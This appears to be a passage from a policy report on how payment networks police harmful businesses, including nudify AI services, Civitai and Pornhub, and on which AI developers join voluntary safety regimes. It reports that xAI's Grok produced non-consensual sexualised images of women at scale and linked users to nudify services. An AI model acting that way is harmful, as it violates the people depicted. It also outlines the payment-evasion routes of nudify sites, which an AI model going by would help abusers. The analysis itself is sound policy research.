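| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | Software sellers, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

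Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but the evidence that complaints drove sellers out of business is weaker. Pharmacies that had received a complaint were no more likely to stop taking payments than sellers that had not. For software, the 38% represents only six accounts, though sellers' messages also suggest closures. In November 2011 one programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the software programmes had closed.

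McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A major software company had complained about each new account the sellers opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had reason to turn them away. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and their business was larger and more profitable. Changing banks was still expensive, because a seller could forfeit held-back revenue, in many cases more than $1 million.

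The study covered only Visa payments. Some sellers had learned to recognise test buyers, so a refused order did not always mean that the seller had lost its bank.

### Pornhub in December 2020

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published *The Children of Pornhub*, a column by Nicholas Kristof about videos of rape and child sexual abuse on one of the world's most popular pornography sites. Pornhub let people upload videos without proving who they were. Kristof urged Visa and Mastercard to stop serving the site, and both companies said they would investigate. Four days later Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users and removed most options to download videos.

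On 10 December 2020 Mastercard announced that it had found unlawful content on Pornhub and had told the banks involved to stop accepting its cards there. Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate. On 14 December Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders, which reduced its collection from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million. Its owner, MindGeek, had its legal base in Luxembourg and its main offices in Montreal, but neither Luxembourg nor Canada had ordered the removal.

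The timing suggests that losing card payments prompted the largest change, although the restriction on uploads came first. Pornhub also faced bad publicity and calls for legislation, so one cannot attribute the whole response to the card networks.

Pornhub survived the loss of card payments because most visitors paid nothing, advertising brought in much of its income, and it continued to sell subscriptions for cryptocurrency. Verified performers who sold lawful videos through the site also lost their card income. In July 2022 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim that Visa had knowingly helped MindGeek, Pornhub's owner, profit from illegal videos. Within days, Visa and Mastercard also stopped taking payments for advertising through MindGeek's advertising business.

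From October 2021, Mastercard required banks to make sure that adult sites verified the age and identity of everyone who uploaded a video or appeared in one, reviewed material before publishing it, and resolved complaints within seven business days. The rule applied to any site that wanted to accept Mastercard, whatever country it was in.

### Where the networks' power stops

Some countries have their own card schemes. UnionPay dominates cards in China, so a Chinese business with only domestic customers can ignore Visa's and Mastercard's rules. Russia launched its Mir cards in 2015, after Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks because of US sanctions. When the two networks suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, the Visa and Mastercard cards that Russian banks had already issued stopped working abroad but still worked in Russia, because a Russian system processed domestic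 payments.

A national card scheme is harder to extend to foreign customers. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting Russia's Mir cards in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned that they could face sanctions. A merchant that wants customers in Europe or North America will usually still need one of the big networks.

Cryptocurrency avoids the acquiring bank, but customers must be willing to use it. Some sellers in McCoy and colleagues' study tried Bitcoin and PayPal after losing their card accounts, reportedly without success. That evidence dates from 2012, and many more people own cryptocurrency now. Pornhub's subscriptions show that cryptocurrency can at least keep a business open to determined customers.

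Other merchants keep their card accounts by disguising what they sell. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments that McCoy and colleagues observed had the correct business code. Visa then singled out pharmacy codes for stricter treatment, and by the last two months of the study close to 70% of the payments had a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Two other sellers kept their banks by removing only the products of the company that had complained, because the networks would not act on a company's complaint about software that wasn't its own.

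Sellers also tried to keep investigators from placing orders. McCoy (2016) described payment companies that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification from new customers, but this put off genuine buyers as well. A marketer for one such pharmacy complained that only about 10% of his orders were still going through.

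## Payment companies and abusive AI services

A website that sells fake nude pictures has to collect money from customers, just as a pharmacy that advertises through spam does. Payment companies can therefore act against some harmful uses of AI that no developer's usage policy reaches, including uses of open-weight models.

### The services and their customers

A *nudify service* is a website, app or chatbot that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video without that person's consent. The customer often needs only one photo, and most of the people depicted are women and girls. Many of these services run on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux.

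Other sites host the image models, which users can customise with an *adapter*, a small add-on file trained on a handful of pictures to reproduce a drawing style or a particular person's face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters in January 2025 on Civitai, the most active site for sharing them. About 15%, or some 33,000, imitated particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) links a sharp rise in models imitating particular people in August 2024 to the release of Flux, which produced better images and was cheaper to customise.

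Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites for the publication Indicator in July 2025. Wired, which covered the study, reported an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and a combined income of up to $36 million a year. In December, Indicator (2025) reported that ten of the leading sites had received more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, searched more widely. According to its *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), 181 sites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Someone who used three sites counts as three visitors in that total. ISD also included face-swapping and image-editing tools that can produce sexual images, so some visitors may have come for other reasons. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that the trade doubled in a year.

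Income is harder to estimate than traffic because the operators publish no accounts. Most sites offer a few free images and then charge about $0.10 to $0.50 per additional image, or $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription. One service claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, who earn up to 40% of the revenue from customers they bring in. If the claim is true, those customers alone spent at least $6.5 million. Patane (2026) reported the same claim by a prominent service in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* but could not verify it. Services also have a reason to exaggerate, since a large figure attracts more affiliates.

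### How nudify sites take payment

ISD's automated survey found the names or logos of payment companies on many of the 181 sites, including Square on 39, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. ISD did not check whether the sites could take payment through these companies, and some sites may display the logos only to reassure customers.

ISD then traced payments on 28 of the busier sites and found card options that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer clicks "pay by card" and sees what looks like an ordinary checkout. The intermediary charges the card and passes the money to the site in cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may therefore see only a payment to the intermediary, and the nudify site does not need its own acquiring bank.

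This arrangement makes the test purchases that brand owners used against spam pharmacies less effective, because a purchase from a nudify site may reveal only the intermediary's bank. A card network could still press that bank to make the intermediary screen its clients, but the intermediary may be harder to cut off if it also has many lawful customers.

Some sites avoid card payments to the seller. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram that users buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site with more than a million estimated monthly visitors accepted twelve cryptocurrencies. It also recruited "dealers", who used their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut to collect customers' payments. The site advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for dealers. To close that channel, payment companies would have to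 spot which of many individual accounts were being used for business.

The owners are also hard to trace. ISD described one high-traffic service with company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. One company collected the money and another provided the service. One operator often owned several sites, so if it lost one, it could send its customers to another.

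### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai had much more to lose than an anonymous nudify site. It had investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a large public community. Users paid for memberships and for "Buzz", an on-site currency for generating images.

Civitai began changing its rules before it lost card payments. In April 2025 it added several moderation categories to meet the needs of payment processors. 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* that the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm, some fetishes and firearms pointed at people. Creators could no longer earn money from content showing real people, and the site made such content harder to find.

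Civitai's card processor left despite the site's April rules. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that the processor would stop service that Friday, and then that it had pulled out a day early. Civitai did not name the processor. It said some payment companies treated generative AI sites as high-risk, especially those that allowed adult content from users, even if the content was lawful and moderated. It kept the April rules because specialist processors required them before they would begin talks.

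On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) went further and announced the removal of every model and image that depicted a real person, whatever the context, including family-friendly pictures and fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with new payment partners. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed days earlier. The act makes it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent.

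Both the law and the payment companies put pressure on Civitai, so the ban cannot be attributed to either alone. But the Act targets intimate images, and Civitai also banned innocent ones. The payment talks probably did more than the Act to bring about this wider scope and the one-week deadline. This account comes only from Civitai, which had an interest in blaming others for a rule that its users disliked.

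To serve both groups of customers, in October 2025 Civitai turned Civitai Green, a version of its site without adult content, into a separate platform that accepts cards (Civitai, 2025). The main site continued to offer adult content, for which users had to spend a different kind of Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency. The payment companies thus separated their business from lawful pornography without removing it from Civitai.

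### Where the users and models went

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, observed a mass migration of models from Civitai to another site, CivArchive, on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its first new restrictions. CivArchive publishes no content policy. It lists models with links to copies on other platforms, so a model can remain easy to find after its original host has deleted it.

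Volunteers on the chat service Discord also copied real-person models during the short period Civitai gave uploaders before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a general platform for sharing AI models. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so this was about a tenth of the total, and other copies may exist. The volunteers gave their copies generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find the new link.

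Other Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, a rival that let them import their models. But 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported in July that Tensor.Art was "temporarily" restricting pornographic content and content based on real celebrities, and switching off the import tool. The company gave users 72 hours' notice. It blamed requirements from credit card organisations and regulators in several countries, and said the import tool had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai.

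The two cases show why pressure from payment companies can have more effect than a single platform's rule. If Civitai alone had banned models of real people, Tensor.Art could have taken its customers. But Tensor.Art also needed card payments, and it faced the same pressure within two months. Hugging Face, by contrast, does not depend on selling image generation to the public for its income, and 404 Media reported that the company did not answer questions about the models.

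Researchers have not measured how much abuse the bans prevented. Wang and colleagues searched eight hosting sites for models that openly advertised uses those sites forbid. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which 935 offered the likeness of real people. Wagner and Cetinic had earlier counted 33,000 such models on Civitai alone, which suggests that openly advertised models of real people became much rarer. However, the two studies used different methods, and a keyword search would miss files whose names don't reveal their use, such as "Test model".

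Wang and colleagues also found that about 12% of the 23,947 models had been banned by their original host but were still available through CivArchive. Most of the models in the study were for sexual content in general, much of it lawful in many countries, so the 12% measures how many banned models remained available, not how many abusive images people make with them.

The bans made abuse less convenient. Before May 2025, someone could search Civitai for a celebrity's name, look at sample pictures and generate new ones on the site. Afterwards, they had to know about the archive, find the disguised file and run it elsewhere. These extra steps probably deter casual users more than committed ones, who were copying the files.

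### The attorneys general and the network rules

On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general from 44 US states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked each company to describe how it found and cut off sellers of non-consensual deepfakes, to commit to further action, and to look for such sellers without waiting for complaints. They cited the card networks' treatment of Pornhub as a precedent and welcomed steps including Civitai's loss of its processor. Payments Dive reported that the group sent a similar letter to three search engine companies.

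The attorneys general requested information and action in the letter but did not order anything. They mentioned the companies' rights under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to suppress speech. Attorneys general can investigate and sue companies, though, so a request from 47 of them puts some pressure on the companies to respond. This resembles the orchestration that Abbott and Snidal described, in which public officials promote private rules without writing them.

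By June 2026 both networks' content rules covered computer-generated images, and Mastercard's also covered images made by nudify services. A nudify site that openly described its business to an acquiring bank should therefore be unable to accept Mastercard. The sites that ISD studied in early 2026 had little need to be open, since they could hide behind an intermediary.

### Grok and the test of a large company

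Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs with public requests that Grok undress the women or put them in sexual poses. ISD found more than 428,000 posts from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them between the end of December and 11 January, though Grok did not necessarily fulfil every request. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

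On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Five days later it added safeguards against "undressing" edits. ISD still counted more than 33,000 requests for such edits in February and 15,000 in March, although Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Patane also saw Grok recommend and link to nudify services when users asked which app had made a picture.

In January, xAI responded to public outrage by limiting its image tool to paying users. Fortune noted that those users had credit card details on file, so X could evidently still take card payments at the height of the scandal. Civitai, by contrast, lost card payments while it was tightening its rules. Payment companies may have pressed xAI in private, but they did not cut off X before xAI restricted the tool.

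One possible explanation is that Grok's abusive images were not for sale at first. When users made them for free in December, the card networks had no transaction to block. The image tool became a paid feature on 9 January, which brought it closer to what Mastercard's rule forbids, but the extra safeguards came only five days later. Card networks can act about that quickly, though, since they stopped payments to Pornhub six days after the New York Times column about it.

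The size of the company probably mattered as well. X brings its acquiring bank far more in fees than a small shop does, and it can afford lawyers. Its subscriptions also pay for many lawful things, so a network that cut off payment to stop the images would have punished every subscriber. Regulators and the public could demand a change to one feature instead. The European Commission opened an investigation into X later that month.

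These reasons may justify treating X differently, but they also show a weakness in payment enforcement. Payment companies never visibly applied to X the measure that cost Civitai most of its ordinary income, although X's tool was producing abusive images before a much larger audience. One case cannot establish that payment companies always spare large firms, and Pornhub was large when they acted against it.

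### The Steam and itch.io dispute

People who object to payment companies acting as enforcers often cite the case of two video game stores, Steam and itch.io. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, published an open letter to executives at payment companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The group said the stores were selling games that featured rape, incest and child sexual abuse, and that it had turned to the payment companies because Steam had ignored its complaints.

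Steam, owned by the American company Valve, then adopted a rule against content that might break the standards of payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed a number of adult games. On 24 July itch.io hid all its adult games from its search and browsing pages while it reviewed them. This affected many developers whose games had nothing to do with the campaign. About a week later itch.io began to restore the free adult games.

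Valve and Mastercard disagreed about who was responsible. According to a GamingOnLinux reader's summary of Valve's account (2025), Mastercard dealt with the payment processors and declined Valve's request to talk directly. The processors cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to its brand. Mastercard (2025) replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases.

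Both accounts could be accurate, because a bank or processor that fears a penalty may object to a game that Mastercard has never looked at. But Mastercard can prohibit lawful sales that may harm its reputation, a power it did not mention in its reply, so a processor had some reason to worry about lawful but offensive games.

The harm to lawful sellers extends beyond two game stores. A spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey reported a ban from Stripe, a large payment processor. He objected that Stripe was profiting from AI platforms that exploited the same workers' images. The association has an interest in the issue, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer its survey. Still, a policy that bans consenting performers while serving sites that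 copy them without consent has its priorities backwards.

### The reply to the critics

Defenders of payment enforcement can answer that a nudify service, unlike a game about a crime, has real victims, because each sale requires a real person's photograph. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* made this distinction while criticising the pressure on itch.io, noting that people had used models from Civitai to harm others. Operators of nudify services also hide from courts, and a woman in Spain may have no practical way to sue a company registered in Belize.

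Governments have increasingly backed this distinction. IWF's *CSA partners from around the world join forces* reported that the British government announced plans in December 2025 to outlaw nudification apps. A card network that refuses payments for a service the law already forbids is not imposing its own taste. On this view, a vague standard about reputation caused the trouble at Steam and itch.io, and the networks could avoid a repeat by limiting enforcement to unlawful sales, telling merchants which rule they had broken and hearing their appeals.

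That answer is convincing for nudify services, but less so for sites that host models. Civitai's ban covered satire of politicians and harmless fan art as well as tools for abuse. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among the deleted files, although most depicted female celebrities. A narrower rule would have required Civitai to judge each model's likely use or check consent, which takes more work than deleting everything. Civitai said it was working on standards for verifying consent, so it did not regard the blanket ban as the only possible rule.

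### Which AI harms payment companies can reach

Payment companies have the most influence when a service sells to the public, depends on that income and does something most countries forbid. The last condition matters because Mastercard's rule on legality follows local law. If one country bans AI-generated political advertisements and its neighbour permits them, the rule does not ban them worldwide.

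| Harm | Who pays whom | What payment companies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify services | Customers pay the site, often through an intermediary | Cut off the site and press the intermediary |
| Models that copy real people | Users pay the hosting site for memberships and images | Make the host change its rules, but not recall copies |
| Abuse of a general chatbot | Subscribers pay for many lawful uses too | Threaten the whole company's income |
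| Open-weight models on a user's own computer | Nobody | Nothing |
| Government surveillance or cyberattacks | A state pays its own staff and contractors | Very little |

Payment companies have the least influence over abuse that uses free open-weight models. On the message board 4chan, where users post photographs and ask strangers to "nudify" them, ISD found that links led mainly to guides and open-source software. Some people who fulfil these requests advertise paid services, but others do it for the group's admiration. Those who work for free can run a downloaded model on their own machines, so there is no payment for a card network to refuse.

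Payment companies also have no leverage over a state that wants to use AI against its critics. The state can buy hardware in bulk, hire engineers and pay a contractor by bank transfer, so it doesn't need a merchant account. Payment companies could refuse to serve a private supplier that also sells to the public, but a supplier with a government customer can do without card sales.

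## Which AI developers join voluntary safety regimes and which stay out

A card network can cut off a nudify site only once the site is selling images, and it cannot make a developer test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Governments and companies have tried to fill that gap with *voluntary regimes*, sets of safety commitments that developers may join or decline without legal penalty. Developers that have joined a regime are its *participants*, and the rest are *outsiders*. A company may join one of the five main regimes and refuse another.

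### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

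Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the official text and lists the companies. In its press release, the government stressed the strongest promise, not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

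Four more companies joined just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Many of the twenty signatories did not keep their promise to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

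According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. Eight of the twelve described conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the twenty signatories had published a framework with capability thresholds ten months after the deadline.

No one penalised the rest, and the commitments have no secretariat or procedure for removing a company. The British government last updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the frameworks were due.

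### An industry body and a Chinese counterpart

Member companies run the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and show a commitment to safety. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and has helped fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies outside the Forum don't receive that information, so this regime has the clearest benefit reserved for members.

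Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed China's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat sits in a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the commitments. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese text puts less weight on thresholds at which a company would withhold a model.

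### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers them one way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. Those providers must sort each such risk into measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They can therefore see in advance what level of capability would require new safeguards.

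A provider that signs the EU's GPAI Code of Practice may rely on it to show compliance with the AI Act, while one that refuses has to prove compliance by other means. The European Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also promised signatories more predictability and less administration. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

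The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025) of Euronews. By September 2026 the Commission's page showed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some small firms had disappeared from the list, and the page did not explain why. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and all Chinese developers were absent.

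Signing became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The office can now demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Signatories also sit on a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), an article in a German online magazine, described the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, as a kind of early-warning system for the companies. There the office told them that evidence of how people use a model after release would count in assessing its risks. It also said that they could invoke "marginal risk" only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. Marginal risk is the argument that a model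 adds little danger because similar models are already available. Signatories therefore learn early how the regulator interprets the Code, but its interpretation can become stricter after they sign.

### The White House Accord

The newest of the five is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

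- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), during both training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
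- An independent committee of the board should oversee the work and receive reports from both sets of checkers.

The Accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also had no penalties or timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The signatories added dates on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026), a Singaporean news broadcaster, reported the White House's statement:

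| Due | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

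Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for finishing the standards that the auditor would presumably check. As CNA reported it, the statement set no penalty for missing a deadline and did not require the auditors' findings to be published. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could approve two companies that meet very different ones.

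In November, after the Accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised mechanisms for shutting models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety organisation, thought the pledge was too weak.

### Fourteen developers and five regimes

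The table shows where fourteen leading developers stood in December 2026. Its source lists have different dates, shown in the headings. "Signed, no framework" marks a developer that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no safety framework when METR checked in December 2025.

| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024–25) | Frontier Model Forum (members admitted 2023–24) | China's commitments (first signatories, 2024) | EU Code (September 2026) | White House Accord (December 2026) |
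|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Member | No | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Member | No | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Member | No | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Member | No | No | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | No | No | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Member | No | Signed | No |
| Amazon | Signed | Member | No | Signed | No |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | No | No | Signed | No |
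| DeepSeek | No | No | Signed | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | Signed | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | No |
| Zhipu | Signed, no framework | No | Signed | No | No |
| MiniMax | Signed, no framework | No | Unconfirmed | No | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | No |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to all four regimes outside China. None of the six Chinese developers belongs to the Forum, the EU Code or the Accord. The Seoul commitments are the only regime with both Chinese and non-Chinese members, and neither of the two Chinese members in the table had kept the promise to publish.

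A mark in the table shows that a company made a promise, not that the company kept it. A missing framework may mean that a company does no safety testing, or that it tests its models but publishes nothing. Under the EU Code, developers of the most advanced models give their frameworks to the AI Office and do not always have to publish more than a summary, so Mistral could have a framework that METR cannot see.

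### The reasons developers gave

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU Code because it created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also argued that it would slow the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

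xAI gave its reasons at the end of the same month. It said it supported AI safety and would therefore sign the safety chapter, but it called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright rules as overreach. The Commission's page spells out the consequence, which is that xAI has to demonstrate its compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

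Mistral, by contrast, has not refused a regime on principle. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act, and within days Mistral said it would sign the Code. A company can want a delay and still prefer the easiest route to compliance if the delay never comes. Mistral has given no comparable public explanation for its missing Seoul framework.

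Other motives can only be inferred. Authors were suing Meta over its use of books for training, so the company had a reason to avoid new promises about copyright. It had also released open-weight models, whose use it cannot monitor. Either concern could explain Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, but his statement does not establish that they determined Meta's decision. xAI already had a safety framework, so the chapter it signed probably added less work than the ones it declined.

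*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped recruit other companies.

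The drafters may have hoped that a voluntary pact would head off stricter law. Zuckerberg, however, publicly presented the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on. The text also acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, which would be odd to include if the only aim was to prevent legislation.

It is less clear why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* named Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, among the guests who attended the meeting but did not sign, and gave no reason. Both companies earn a great deal from cloud computing, but the Accord does not seem to have been meant only for firms that mainly build models. Google, which also has a large cloud business, signed, as did Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips.

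Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi may not have refused to join the Accord, since there is no reason to think they had the chance. All six companies behind it are American, and Trump presented it as a White House initiative. The Chinese developers could have signed the EU Code, which is open to any provider of a general-purpose model at any time.

### Joining a regime as joining a club

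Economists use *club theory* to explain why people pay for goods they share with a limited group. Members of a swimming club share the pool, and a fence keeps out people who haven't paid. Potoski and Prakash, whose studies of ISO 14001 appear above, applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Firms that join one pay to comply with its rules and share its good reputation, which outsiders cannot use.

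An AI developer can expect three main benefits from joining a regime. Its reputation may improve with customers, staff and investors. It may gain access to regulators and some influence over how they interpret the rules. And joining may protect it from stricter law, either by satisfying an existing law or by persuading legislators that they need not write one. If *R*, *A* and *L* stand for these benefits and *C* for the cost of following the rules, a firm should join when

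*R* + *A* + *L* > *C*

What a developer expects to spend on joining a voluntary safety regime depends on whether anyone checks that it follows the rules. Suppose a regime's good name is worth $5 million a year to any member. Meeting the rules would cost a careful developer an extra $1 million a year, because it already does most of what they require, and a careless one $10 million. If the regime expels members that break the rules, only the careful developer joins, and customers can rely on membership as a sign of care. If nobody checks, the careless developer can also join, change nothing and collect the $5 million. Customers eventually notice, the good name loses its value, and the careful developer has less reason to stay.

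### Testing the theory on the table

Meta provides the best test because it joined one regime and refused another while its business stayed broadly the same. It stayed out of the EU Code, which outside experts wrote and a regulator could enforce with fines, but signed the Accord, which was drafted by its own chief executive and had no penalties and the goodwill of the US government. Under the theory, the Accord offered Meta a similar kind of benefit with a much smaller burden. The comparison is imperfect because the decisions came fourteen months apart, and Meta's view of safety rules may have changed in that time.

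xAI's partial signature also fits. It appears to have weighed each chapter separately, accepted the one that cost it least and given up the legal convenience of the others.

Access to regulators is a benefit in at least two of the regimes. Signatories of the EU Code have their taskforce. Participants in the Accord met the White House task force in December, and the resulting statement covered the Accord and repeated the government's view, which the companies shared, that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. A company at such a meeting can influence how the government describes a risk that the company's own research has raised.

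The theory may also explain why Chinese developers stayed out of the EU Code. A company gains little from an easier way to prove compliance if it thinks European law does not apply to it, as DeepSeek told Italy's regulator, or if it doubts the Commission would collect a fine from it. The AI Act also exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses systemic risk, so the Code is less valuable to companies that publish their weights. Mistral publishes weights too, but it has much more to lose in Europe, its home market.

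Microsoft and Amazon do not fit the theory so well. The Accord placed little burden on signatories, had the president's approval and added few obligations to those the two companies had already accepted at Seoul, yet neither joined. Perhaps they had little to gain from signing a text drafted by a rival, or perhaps they expected the auditing to become expensive. The theory can accommodate either explanation, which is a weakness. Nobody outside a company can measure *R*, *A* and *L*, so someone who already knows what the company did can nearly always find values that make its choice look sensible.

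Nationality explains the table about as well as incentives do. The Accord's members were American, and the signatories of the Chinese commitments were Chinese. The two explanations overlap, since a developer usually gains most from the approval of its own government. But nationality cannot explain why some companies from the same country made different choices. For instance, Zhipu and MiniMax signed at Seoul, while Moonshot and Xiaomi did not.

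The Seoul commitments support the prediction about checking. Signing was easy because a company only had to agree to a text and publish a document months later. Twenty companies signed, and eight of them had no full safety framework by the end of 2025. Some of the eight may have had little to assess, because their models were well behind the most capable ones. They still kept the reputational benefit of signing without publishing a full framework, the one step outsiders could easily verify.

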